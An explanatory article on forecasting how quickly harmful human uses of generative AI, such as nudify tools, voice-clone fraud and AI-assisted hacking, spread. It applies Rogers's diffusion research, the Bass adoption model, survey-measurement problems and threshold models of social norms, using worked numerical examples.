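# Forecasting how quickly harmful uses of AI spread: adoption curves, social norms and early warning signs

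## What is being forecast

Forecasting the spread of harmful AI uses means estimating how many people will use an AI capability to cause harm, in which group, and by what date. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Pupils have already used it to make fake nude images of classmates, fraudsters to write their messages, and hackers to help them break into computers. Each practice started with a few people, and forecasters try to estimate how long it will take to become common.

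Two older bodies of research bear on that question. One is on diffusion, the process by which a new tool or practice spreads through a population. Its early cases included the slow switch of Iowa farmers to hybrid corn, and the sociologist Everett Rogers counted 3,085 publications on the subject in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983). The other is on social norms, and it examines how people's behaviour depends on what they think others do and approve of. Much of the diffusion research followed things that public agencies or companies wanted people to adopt, so its lessons need some care when applied to harmful uses.

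### Five levels of spread

People who ask how common a harmful use has become may mean any of five things: whether somebody has shown the capability working, how many people can afford it and have the skill to use it, how many know of it, how many have tried it, or how many use it regularly and cause harm with it. "Uptake", the share of a stated population that has used a capability for a harmful purpose, fits only the last two, and a forecaster has to specify whether it includes anyone who has done so once or only regular users.

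Suppose, with invented numbers, a country of 10 million adults and a program that imitates a person's voice from a recording.

| Level | Adults | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | (yes, since launch) | |
| Can get the program | 9,000,000 | 90% |
| Know of it | 6,000,000 | 60% |
| Have tried it at least once to deceive someone | 40,000 | 0.4% |
| Use it regularly to defraud people | 2,000 | 0.02% |

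A journalist could truthfully write that nine in ten adults can now fake a relative's voice, while an official could truthfully write that one in 5,000 does so regularly, a share 4,500 times smaller. Download counts would not show how many people misuse the program, because it is a dual-use technology, meaning that it has ordinary legitimate uses but can also be used for harm. Perhaps 800,000 adults have used it to narrate a video or amuse a child.

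The number of users is also a poor guide to the amount of harm. If each of the 2,000 regular fraudsters calls ten people a week, together they make 20,000 fraudulent calls a week, and in two weeks they make as many as the 40,000 one-time users ever did. Not every use succeeds, either. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a causal chain that runs from development through diffusion and use to initial harm. A criminal who has an AI system write deceptive messages to a company's staff has reached the stage of use, but the initial harm occurs only if the criminal gets at the company's information.

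Ordinary uses of AI have the same gaps between levels. In the six-country survey behind the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 61% of people had used a generative AI system at some time and 34% did so weekly, but only 6% used AI to get news, according to the report's abstract. Awareness was 90%, according to NewscastStudio's *Public use of generative AI grows* (2025). The levels also moved at different speeds, with awareness rising from 78% to 90% over one year while weekly use nearly doubled.

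People must hear of an innovation before they can use it, but awareness may be a poor guide to use because the delay between them varies. Rogers reports that when a new weed spray reached Iowa farmers, 10% were using it 1.7 years after 10% had heard of it, but the gap was 3.1 years at the 92% mark. The delay varied more across products. Farmers took an average of 2.1 years to go from first hearing of the spray to using it, and 9 years for hybrid corn. People also stop using innovations. A study of Wisconsin farmers found that in a given year about as many gave up an innovation as took it up for the first time. The share of a fixed group that currently uses something may therefore be flat or falling, even though the share that has ever tried it cannot fall.

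### A population, a time window and a definition of use

Even with the level settled, the measured adoption rate depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. The U.S. Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until the autumn of 2025 it asked about use in producing goods or services, and that November it switched to use in any business function. The measured share rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new question, which let firms report AI they were already using in marketing or administration. Some researchers had taken the earlier, lower figures as a sign that AI was spreading slowly among firms. A growth curve fitted across the change in wording would have produced a misleading forecast of rapid growth.

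The adoption rate also depends on which population is measured. Kathryn Bonney and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of American firms used AI, or 32% when each firm was weighted by its number of employees. The weighted figure is higher because large firms use AI more. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 37% among firms with 250 employees or more.

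For harmful uses, the gap between populations can be far wider. If 0.2% of pupils have made a fake nude image of a classmate, and these pupils are scattered at random among schools of 1,000, the chance that a school has none of them is 0.998^1000, or about 14%. About 86% of schools would then have at least one case. Pupils who copy one another would bunch the cases into fewer schools, so a forecaster has to know something about imitation to convert the share of pupils into the share of schools.

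A question precise enough to forecast might be "By the end of 2027, what share of adults aged 18 to 24 in Britain will have made an AI-generated sexual image of a real person, without that person's consent, in the previous twelve months?" The answer would be different if the question said "ever" instead of "in the previous twelve months", or "made or shared" instead of "made".

### Rogers's account of how new things spread

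The common pattern in diffusion research is the S-curve, in which the cumulative number of adopters grows slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Rogers explains the shape by word of mouth. At first, few people know anyone who has tried the new thing. As adopters tell others, the pace rises until about half of the eventual adopters have joined. It then slows because fewer people are left who have not adopted. A plot of new adopters per year is bell-shaped.

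Rogers divided the bell curve of adoption dates into five groups by their distance from the average date, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely the dates spread around the average. Innovators, the first 2.5%, adopt more than two standard deviations before the average date. Early adopters, the next 13.5%, adopt between two and one standard deviations before it, and the early majority, the next 34%, adopt within one standard deviation before it. The late majority, another 34%, adopt within one standard deviation after it, and laggards, the last 16%, adopt later still. If the average date falls six years after launch and the standard deviation is two years, the innovators have adopted by year two, the early adopters by year four and the early majority by year six.

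Forecasters easily read too much into these shares, which follow from the shape of the bell curve, whatever the product. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), which applies Rogers's scheme to conversations on criminal forums, calls them "indicative only". The shares also cover only people who eventually adopt. Rogers concedes that his scheme leaves out those who never do, and with harmful uses that may be nearly everyone. If 2% of students have used a nudify tool (software that makes a fake nude or sexual image from a photograph of a clothed person), they are the innovators of a future mass practice only if nearly all students will eventually use one. If only 2.5% ever will, the spread is mostly over. The 2% figure alone cannot distinguish the two cases, which is why the Bass model, a 1969 equation for adoption curves, treats the ceiling (the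 share that will ever adopt) as a separate quantity.

Rogers thought that a new idea takes off between roughly 10% and 25% adoption, and that afterwards it is "probably impossible to stop". That may be true of weed spray, but Rogers's own example of a harmful innovation, aircraft hijacking, declined in the United States while uptake was still tiny. Hijackings there multiplied from 1968, as hijackers learned from press reports what had worked and changed their methods when the authorities blocked one. About 80% of the first seventy attempts succeeded. By 1971–72, with airport checks in force and news organisations withholding the details, the success rate had dropped to 29% and attempts began to fall, although the practice did spread to other countries.

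### Five attributes that speed adoption

Rogers names five attributes that affect how fast an innovation spreads, each as potential users perceive it. Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces. Compatibility is how well it fits people's values, past experience and needs. Complexity, the only one that slows adoption, is how hard it seems to understand and use. Trialability is how far people can experiment with it on a small scale before committing, and observability is how easily others can see the results.

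A generic one-click image tool does well on most of these. For someone who wants a fake picture, it has a large advantage over editing a photograph by hand. It takes almost no learning, and a trial takes one picture and a few seconds. Observability is mixed, because a whole class may see the picture without knowing who made it. Low compatibility is the main thing slowing adoption, since making such a picture goes against most people's values, though those values may be weaker in some groups of friends.

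A generic hacking tool that writes code for its user has a different profile. Its purpose fits a criminal's needs, but its advantage is less certain. Experienced criminals already have methods that work, and some of the forum users whom Dupont and colleagues followed in the first seven months of 2025 considered AI more of a distraction than an asset. The user still has to choose a target and understand what the code does. A failed trial may attract the police, and successful criminals seldom publish their results. Most of these traits depend on how much work the tool leaves to the user. An AI agent that carried out an attack from start to finish would be much simpler to use, so a forecast based on the older profile would be too low.

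Rogers also notes that an innovation's relative advantage can change as its price falls. A pocket calculator cost about $250 in 1972 and about $10 a few years later, so researchers who measured its relative advantage at the start would have missed most of the reason for its success. A more basic weakness in this evidence is that most of the studies asked about attributes after people had already adopted the innovation, which Rogers calls "postdiction instead of prediction". Support is strongest for relative advantage, compatibility and complexity, and weaker for trialability and observability. The attributes are a sensible checklist for comparing two tools, but they do not show when people will adopt either one.

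### Two kinds of norm

Compatibility with people's values depends partly on what they believe about one another. Forecasters need to distinguish two kinds of belief, which psychologists call descriptive and injunctive norms. A descriptive norm is what people believe others do. It influences behaviour because people take what others do as evidence of what is sensible or effective. An injunctive norm is what people believe others approve or disapprove of. It influences behaviour through the prospect of social reward or punishment.

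Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, point out that norms about what people do are easy to confuse with norms about what people approve of, because people usually do what others approve of. Their experiments on littering separated the two. In one, 139 hospital visitors returned to a car park and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. When the floor was clean, 11% dropped the handbill; when the researchers had strewn the floor with rubbish, 41% did. Disapproval of littering was presumably the same in both cases. According to FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, Bergquist and colleagues again found in 2021 that the state of the surroundings influenced littering. So a forecaster who learns that nearly all students condemn fake nude images has learned about the injunctive norm (what people approve of), but not how many students believe that others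 are making them.

### Why hidden behaviour is hard to count

Rogers could report the number of CAT scanners in American hospitals year by year, from 6 in 1973 to 1,471 in 1980, because hospitals buy such machines openly and the sales are recorded. People who misuse AI have strong reasons to hide it, so researchers have to survey them, count victims, or watch the places where sellers advertise, and each method has its own errors.

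Surveys might seem bound to undercount, since some users will deny what they did. For rare behaviour the opposite error can be larger. Let u be the true share of users, d the share of users who deny it, and f the share of non-users who say yes by mistake or as a joke. Then

measured share = u(1 − d) + (1 − u)f.

Suppose 0.5% of people are users, half of them deny it, and 1% of non-users wrongly say yes. The survey estimate will be about 1.2%, more than twice the true rate. If real use then doubles to 1%, the estimate rises only to about 1.5%. The false answers inflate the level of use and hide most of its growth, which is what a forecaster most wants to see.

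The problem is worse when surveys measure money. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) showed that cybercrime losses are so concentrated that a representative sample of people is not a representative sample of losses. In a worked example quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Good News on Security* (2012), researchers ask 5,000 people about their losses and scale the answers up to 200 million. One person who falsely claims to have lost $25,000 adds $1 billion to the national total, and no one can report a negative loss to cancel it. Offenders are just as concentrated, so a survey of 5,000 adults in the invented country above would include, on average, one regular voice fraudster, and more than a third of such surveys would include none.

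Counting victims avoids relying on offenders to tell the truth, but it misses people who do not know that they were harmed or that AI was involved. A person may never learn that a fake image of them is circulating in a private chat. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email usually cannot tell whether an AI system wrote it, and a hacked company may not notice for a long time. Reports also rise when police forces or schools make reporting easier, even if the number of offences stays the same.

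Dupont and colleagues describe a market in which vendors make exaggerated claims for criminal AI products, some of which look unfinished or disappear within months for lack of buyers. Discussion on criminal forums can also overstate or understate use, because investigators and security analysts pose as criminals and add to the talk, while real criminals may keep their most valuable methods to themselves. Firms that sell protection have reason to inflate the threat, and academics can overstate it too. The same paper describes a report from MIT's Sloan School of Management that put the share of ransomware (malicious software that locks up files for payment) using AI at 80%, a figure that security professionals later debunked. On Rogers's curve, 80% would place the practice deep in the late majority, so a forecaster who started from that figure would have expected the growth to be nearly over.

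## Adoption-curve models and what they can predict

Rogers's adopter groups describe a finished adoption curve. Forecasting a practice in its second year requires a model that turns a few early observations into dates and numbers. The usual starting point is an equation by Frank Bass, a marketing researcher at Purdue University. Bass (1969) tested it on eleven consumer durables (long-lasting household goods) and predicted well when sales would peak and how high. Those tests used historical data, however, and a curve that fits a complete sales record may still predict poorly from an incomplete one.

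### The Bass model

Bass gave two reasons why a person who will eventually adopt a product might do so now. One is influence that does not depend on other adopters, such as an advertisement or a news story, and the other is imitation. The coefficient p measures the strength of the first and q the strength of the second. If F is the share of eventual adopters who already have the product, each remaining eventual adopter adopts at a rate of p + qF per year. That rate equals p at launch, when there is nobody to copy, and rises towards p + q.

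The people who have yet to adopt make up a share of 1 − F, so the share of adopters grows at the speed

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

The first bracket grows as there are more people to copy, while the second shrinks as non-adopters run out. Together they produce the S-curve.

The equation has an exact solution. Dividing both sides by the right-hand side and integrating from launch, when F = 0, gives

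(p + qF)/(1 − F) = p·e^((p+q)t),

where t is the number of years since launch and e is the constant 2.718. Solving for F gives

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)t)).

The number of adopters at time t is m × F(t), where m is the ceiling.

Adoption is fastest where a small rise in F no longer increases the product of the two brackets. That happens when q(1 − F) = p + qF, or F = 1/2 − p/(2q), so the peak always comes a little before half of the eventual adopters have joined. Putting this value into the intermediate formula makes its left side equal to q. So q = p·e^((p+q)t), and the peak falls at

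t = ln(q/p)/(p + q),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If p is larger than q, the date is negative, which means that adoption is fastest at launch and declines from then on. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, a technical note for a marketing textbook, give blockbuster films as an example.

### A worked example

*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. The averages were p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, with time measured in years.

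| Years after launch | Share of eventual adopters who have joined | Share joining per year at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2.3 | 10% | 6% |
| 6.2 (peak) | 46% | 11% |
| 11.8 | 90% | 4% |

Over the whole process about 21% of adopters join independently of others and the rest join by imitation.

Different kinds of intervention change the two coefficients. Suppose a nudify tool spreads at these average rates and a ban on advertising halves p. The peak then comes 8.2 years after launch instead of 6.2, and adoption at the peak hardly changes, at 10% of eventual users a year. If schools instead persuade pupils to stop showing such pictures around, and q halves, the peak comes at 8.4 years and adoption at the peak falls to about 6% a year. Neither measure changes how many people eventually use the tool, because the model fixes m separately.

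Sultan and colleagues found that the coefficients vary with the kind of innovation, the country, the form of the model and the method of estimation, so the averages are not constants of human behaviour. Some of the spread in published values comes from researchers' choices of model and estimation method.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

The table above gives shares of eventual adopters, but a survey gives only the share of the whole population, so a forecaster has to infer the ceiling. To see why that is hard, multiply the Bass equation by m and write N for the number of adopters so far:

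new adopters per year = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N².

While N is small, the last term is close to zero, so we can estimate little from early data beyond the product pm and the difference q − p. A product with a ceiling of 1 million adopters, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 gains about 36,000 adopters in its first year. So does a product with a ceiling of 10 million, p = 0.003 and q = 0.353, because it has the same pm and q − p. After two years, their cumulative totals differ by only about 2%.

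The logistic curve, which is the Bass model with p set to zero, shows the same thing in a form closer to survey data. It includes only imitation, so it needs some initial users. Suppose two harmful uses each start with 0.1% of the population and grow at a rate of 1 a year, which nearly triples the number of users in the first year. One has a ceiling of 5% and the other 50%.

| Year | Uptake, ceiling 5% | Uptake, ceiling 50% |
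|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.26% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.66% | 0.73% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| 6 | 4.5% | 22% |
| 8 | 4.9% | 43% |

In year 2, a survey of 5,000 people who all answered honestly would find about 33 users in one case and 36 in the other. Chance alone moves such a count by about six either way. By year 4 the curves would be easy to tell apart with the same survey, but by then the smaller practice has passed its midpoint.

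Real forecasts are systematically biased. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, examined Bass models fitted by the usual method of minimizing squared errors. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of adopters in the last year of data, whenever the data ended. Across twelve innovations, each 10% rise in observed adoption went with a rise of about 5% in the estimated ceiling and a fall of about 10% in q. The estimates drifted by about the same amounts in data simulated from a Bass curve, where the model was exactly right. With realistic amounts of noise and data, the method could underestimate m (the ceiling) and p by 20% and overestimate q by 30%.

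If all three errors occurred together in the worked example, the forecaster would place the peak at 5.8 years instead of 6.2 and get the number of people joining that year nearly right. The forecast would look sound for several years, but its final total would be a fifth too low. For someone tracking a harmful use, the typical mistake is therefore to conclude too early that the practice has nearly finished spreading. However, Bemmaor and Lee found in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* that estimates can drift the opposite way when the curve is skewed differently.

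Researchers have tried to solve the problem with better estimation methods. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods from simple regression to genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidate answers by mixing and mutating them. It cites a 2004 comparison in which a genetic algorithm gave unbiased estimates from sales data that stopped before the peak. A better search helps when the ordinary method settles on the wrong curve, but it cannot help much in year 2 of the table above, where both curves fit equally well. A more flexible model doesn't help either. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added free parameters for six innovations, the estimates drifted more.

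### Borrowing from similar products

The standard remedy is to take p and q from products that have already spread and to estimate the ceiling separately. In the 1990s, researchers forecasting satellite television subscriptions asked managers whether adoption would look more like that of colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s, and the managers chose cable. For AI misuse, the comparable past cases, which forecasters call a reference class, could come from earlier consumer technologies that people used to cause harm.

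Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) tested the method on US consumer electronics in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*. They estimated p and q for 23 older products from sales up to 1995, then used those values to forecast the yearly sales of 21 newer ones. The forecast error is the average miss as a percentage of the product's average yearly sales.

| Where p and q came from | Average error |
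|---|---|
| The new product's own full sales record | 14% |
| The best-matching older product, picked in hindsight | 30% |
| Several older products combined | 53–59% |
| The single older product that looked most similar | 65% |
| One older product picked at random | 69% |
| Averages from two published lists | 69% and 103% |

Choosing the most similar product was not reliably better than choosing one at random. Combining several products helped, but using more than five or six added little. All these errors are smaller than a real forecaster should expect, because Goodwin and colleagues took the ceiling from the new products' actual sales, which a real forecaster would not have.

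Goodwin and colleagues also found that imitation had become stronger. After allowing for the length of the sales records, q was on average 0.49 higher for the newer products, perhaps because of the internet or because prices fell faster. A forecaster in 1995 could not have known this. Adding 0.49 to the average q would bring the peak in the worked example forward from 6.2 years to 3.7. If AI tools spread by imitation faster than older products did, forecasts that borrow those products' parameters will give dates that are too late.

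It is also unclear which products count as similar. When the same researchers compared 54 American products in five groups, from farm equipment to consumer electronics, they found no significant difference in p or q between groups. Knowing a product's category helped little in predicting its adoption, so "other AI tools" may be a poor reference class for a nudify tool. Lilien and colleagues point out that sales histories come almost entirely from products that caught on, so a forecast based on them predicts success for any product. Many criminal AI products vanish within months, as Dupont and colleagues found, and leave no sales history.

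Forecasters usually estimate the ceiling by asking people whether they intend to buy. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014) reviews the weaknesses of such surveys, several of which are worse for harmful uses. People understate their intention to buy things that others disapprove of. Imitators cannot know what they will do until they see others doing it. Asking people to predict their own behaviour also makes them more likely to act as they predicted, which is a reason for caution about asking teenagers whether they expect to make fake nude images.

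A forecaster with good values for all three parameters still needs to know when the curve starts. According to the same review, new kinds of consumer durable spent an average of ten years on the market before adoption took off. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) examined the delay between a product's development and its arrival in shops. A longer delay was associated with a lower p and a later peak, and including the delay improved early forecasts significantly. The equivalent for a harmful AI use might be the time between a research demonstration and the first program that requires no skill to use, which a forecaster can observe before uptake begins.

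Bass advised against applying his model until adoption reached 1–3% of its peak level. For a harmful use that will peak at 5% of a population, that threshold is 0.05–0.15% of the population, which is too small for most surveys to detect. A forecaster who does not know the peak level also cannot tell when adoption has reached the threshold.

### Forecasting new AI models at launch

A more recent method also borrows from the histories of similar products but does not assume a fixed curve shape. *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to forecast the uptake of open large language models, which generate text and which anyone can download. (The "diffusion" in the title is a machine-learning technique, unrelated to the spread of innovations.) The method combines facts known before launch, such as the organisation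 behind the model and the conditions of access, with the histories of similar releases and any early data. It produces many possible futures instead of a single curve, so a user can estimate the chance that uptake passes a given level.

The system beat Bass-type models and several machine-learning rivals on the language models and on a separate set of Intel computer chips. Part of its advantage comes from the way software spreads. Rankings and recommendation lists can push a release to many people in a day, and a small fraction of releases receive most of the attention. Two releases with similar early numbers can therefore differ greatly in eventual size and duration, and models limited to a fixed family of curve shapes handle this badly.

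Harmful use is hard to measure, which limits how well adoption-curve models can forecast it. Public signals of uptake include stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but a star is little more than a bookmark, so forecasting stars is very different from forecasting misuse.

### Where harmful use breaks the assumptions

Bass treated adoption as a single irreversible step, which suits a refrigerator. People who try a harmful tool may get bored, take fright or find that it works badly. Langrené and colleagues describe a variant of the equation with a term for adopters who stop. Leaving out random variation, it reads

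dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) − μF,

where μ is the rate at which users quit. With the average p and q, and μ = 0.5 (about 39% of users quitting within a year), current use levels off at about 15% of the ceiling. A forecaster who fitted the ordinary Bass model would take that level for the ceiling itself, while new people kept trying the tool and the number of victims kept growing. The ratio of μ to q matters a great deal. When p is close to zero and people quit faster than they recruit others, the practice dies out by itself.

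*A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (2026) simulates individuals who take up a new product only after encountering it often enough within a limited memory, and drop it if they then use it too rarely. The same curve of total usage can come from people who keep using two products side by side, from separate groups loyal to one product each, or from people who repeatedly try a product and give it up. If a monthly survey finds 2% of pupils using a nudify tool every month for a year, the share who used it at some point that year could be 2%, if they are the same pupils each time, or 24%, if they are different pupils each month. To distinguish these cases, a survey has to ask about past use as well as current use, or follow the same people over time.

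In the simulations, a new product could also gain almost no users for a long time because most people had not yet encountered it often enough, and then people switched quickly. Threshold models, in which people join only after a given share of others have, can also produce long periods of little adoption. These results show only what could happen, because the simulated people follow rules that the researchers chose.

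Police, schools and platforms also intervene against harmful uses, which seldom happens with consumer products. A 1994 extension by Bass and two colleagues multiplies the adoption rate by a factor x(t), which rises when prices fall or advertising increases. For harmful use, x could fall as friction (the cost, skill, time and risk involved) rises. If enforcement halved x permanently, the peak in the worked example would move from 6.2 to 12.4 years. Changing x affects only the speed of adoption, so everyone who was going to adopt still does. A law that convinces some people never to start should be modeled as a reduction in m, the total number of eventual adopters.

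Including such factors means the forecaster must predict them too. Goodwin and colleagues' 2014 review cites the view that, for this reason, modelling the ceiling through its causes does not improve accuracy. Enforcement is especially hard to model because it often responds to uptake, as when a rise in cases leads to new laws and blocked websites. Publicity about punishment can also discourage imitators, whereas Bass assumed that existing adopters always encourage others to adopt.

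The product also keeps changing. The usual model for successive generations, published by John Norton and Bass in 1987, gives each generation its own launch date. Each one raises the ceiling and also takes over users of the one before. Suppose an awkward image tool appeals to 1% of adults and an easier one brings in a further 4%. A forecaster who fits a curve to the first tool may correctly predict a plateau at 1%, but uptake then grows again towards 5%. With a new version every few months, no generation lasts long enough for forecasters to fit a useful curve.

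Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, modelled each technology as growing towards a ceiling that rises continuously as related technologies develop. Better image generators, for example, would raise the ceiling for fake images even if nobody had worked on fake images. They then added supply, demand and investment, and found that too much investment, or too strong a link between technologies, produced chaotic booms and busts, in which tiny differences at the start grow until long-range prediction fails. The model reproduced the boom-and-bust pattern in 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens, which are tradable digital certificates of ownership, between 2017 and 2021. Matching one speculative market is weak evidence about AI misuse. Still, a harmful use could also rise steeply and then collapse, and the basic Bass model cannot produce a fall in cumulative adoption.

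The Bass model also counts every adopter equally, although a single capable hacking group may do more damage than thousands of curious amateurs. Small numbers also make the timing random, so an expected date is of little use for rare and severe harms. Langrené and colleagues describe versions of the model in which people adopt one at a time by chance, and the smooth Bass curve appears only as the population becomes very large. Suppose that only 20 groups in the world could carry out some kind of attack with AI, and that each starts independently at the average p of 0.03 a year. The expected wait for the first attacker is 1.7 years, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it is under about two months and the same chance that it is over 3.8 years.

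### Criminal ventures as businesses

Pupils who use a nudify tool resemble consumers, but people who sell the tool or run frauds for a living are closer to small businesses. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) proposes analysing cybercrime in that way, with a six-part framework that it develops through a series of case studies. The example in the table is an invented business that defrauds people with imitated voices.

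| Part | Question | Voice fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What has to exist before the crime can start? | Cheap voice software and recordings of many people's voices |
| Barriers to entry | What does a newcomer have to learn, buy or risk? | A convincing story and a way to receive money |
| Paths to scale | How can one operator reach many victims? | Automated calls |
| Bottlenecks | Which step still limits growth? | Finding people to pass on stolen money |
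| Weak defenders | Why does nobody stop it? | Callers, victims and banks in different countries |
| Saturation | What eventually limits the crime? | Families learn to call back and check |

In the Bass model, barriers to entry affect p, the rate at which people adopt independently of earlier adopters, and saturation limits m, the total number of eventual adopters. Paths to scale have no counterpart because the model counts adopters, and a business that makes ten times as many calls is still one adopter.

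Because of bottlenecks, a large improvement in one step can have a small effect on total output. If a fraudster spends two hours in every ten writing messages and eight moving money, an AI system that writes the messages instantly raises output by a quarter at most. That limit holds only while the other eight hours need a person. Much of the remaining work is dull, and *Crime is boring*, a study of the cybercrime economy, describes an industry that gives tedious maintenance jobs to poorly paid contractors. AI may therefore speed up cybercrime more by taking over this routine labour than by inventing new attacks, and a forecaster who watches only for spectacular attacks could miss the change.

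Lack of funding also limits growth. The framework's creators say in a summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that cybercriminals run technology start-ups with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A criminal group cannot raise venture capital, so it has to pay for new products out of profits. That should make it grow more slowly than a legitimate start-up, and it weakens the investment mechanism behind Roman and Bertolotti's booms. Dual-use technology avoids this limit because legitimate investors pay to develop the voice program and the fraudster only has to buy it. State backing could also overcome the limit.

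Anderson and colleagues suggest that their framework may help predict which new crimes will succeed, and the blog summary gives ransomware as an example of a development it could identify early. The framework doesn't predict rates or dates, and case studies chosen after the event have the same weakness Rogers saw in research on attributes. But the framework's questions are specific enough to test with evidence from criminal forums. For example, if forum users complain mainly about moving money, better software for writing messages should change little.

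## Social norms and tipping points: models and experiments

Costs and bottlenecks largely determine whether criminal businesses grow or stall. Pupils who make fake images of classmates face few costs, and much depends on what their friends will think. The Bass model represents all such social influence with one number, the imitation coefficient q, which is the same for everybody. Sociologists have also built models in which people differ in how many others must act before they do.

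### Granovetter's riot

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the share of a group that the person must see taking part before joining in. The main example was a riot, where the chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows, so each person has a point at which the benefits of joining start to exceed the risks. A few instigators have a threshold of zero and will act alone.

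Granovetter imagines a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, no one would join the first rioter. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

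The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share taking part at step t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

If 60% of people have joined so far, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less takes part at the next step. The process stops when F(r) = r, where r is the share taking part and F(r) is the share whose threshold is r or less.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. With a standard deviation of 12, the rule gives about 4 participants out of 100, and with 13, practically everyone joins. The jump comes at about 12.2, and Granovetter could find no obvious sociological explanation for it. The two populations have the same average threshold and similar shares of instigators, 1.9% and 2.7%. Even a survey that measured the thresholds of 1,000 people perfectly would find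 about 19 instigators in one population and 27 in the other, and chance would typically shift each count by four or five. The survey could therefore easily fail to distinguish a practice that will stay rare from one that nearly everyone will adopt.

Chance also matters when small groups form from the same population. Suppose 1% of people have each threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of the crowds will contain no instigator (threshold 0), and another 14% will contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of the crowds produce one rioter or none, while others may produce a large riot. If school year groups behaved like this, one school could have dozens of fake images and another none, even if their head teachers and neighbourhoods were much the same.

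Most populations are presumably not so finely balanced. Granovetter added friendships to the model by counting friends double. For example, a person with a threshold of 50% would not join 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 if everyone counted equally. But if 15 of those rioters are among the person's 20 friends in the crowd, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. With friendships included, the crowd in which all 100 people had rioted usually produced only one rioter. The crowd with one changed threshold, which had stopped at one rioter, rarely got beyond five or ten. In this model, chain reactions through a whole population were easily disrupted, while small outbreaks were fairly robust.

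### Adding some randomness

Real people do not follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let a person with threshold T join with probability

1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

at each step, where L is the percentage already taking part and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With m = 0.2, someone with a threshold of 25% has about a 1-in-150 chance of joining when nobody else has, and an even chance when 25% have.

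Groups often became easier to predict when people sometimes departed from their thresholds at random. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical point. When people followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With randomness, all of them reached it within about 25 steps, because people who joined at random filled gaps that would have stopped the spread. Groups of 1,000 needed only about 10 steps. Groups of ten were almost as unpredictable with randomness as without it.

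This suggests that harmful AI use could be easier to forecast for a country than for one school class, if people respond to what the whole country does. But teenagers probably respond more to their friends, and groups of friends are small. In the simulations, randomness also started cascades in groups that otherwise had too few instigators, and it never stopped a cascade that would have succeeded. People can try an AI tool on a whim if it takes only a few seconds, so its use may spread with fewer instigators than a more laborious practice would need. A step in these simulations has no fixed length in days, so the model can't be used to predict the date of a cascade.

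### Whether one contact is enough

In Granovetter's basic model, everyone can see everyone else. Most people see only their own contacts, and then the number of contacts they need to hear from before adopting a behaviour makes a large difference to its spread. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call a contagion simple if one source is enough to pass it on, as with a cold or a football score, and complex if people need contact with two or more different sources. Repeated contact with one source makes a simple contagion more likely to spread. If each meeting with a carrier passes on a cold with probability 10%, ten meetings with the same carrier pass it on with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. In a complex contagion, ten recommendations from one friend have no effect on someone who is waiting to hear from a second friend.

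Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might wait for others to act first. An action may have fewer drawbacks or achieve more once others have joined. People may doubt a claim until several others confirm it, or think conduct looks deviant until several friends have taken part. They may also act only once a gathering has worked them up. A fraudster considering a new AI tool has reason to wait for others to confirm that it works, since sellers exaggerate. A boy deciding whether to share a fake nude image is more likely to worry about looking deviant.

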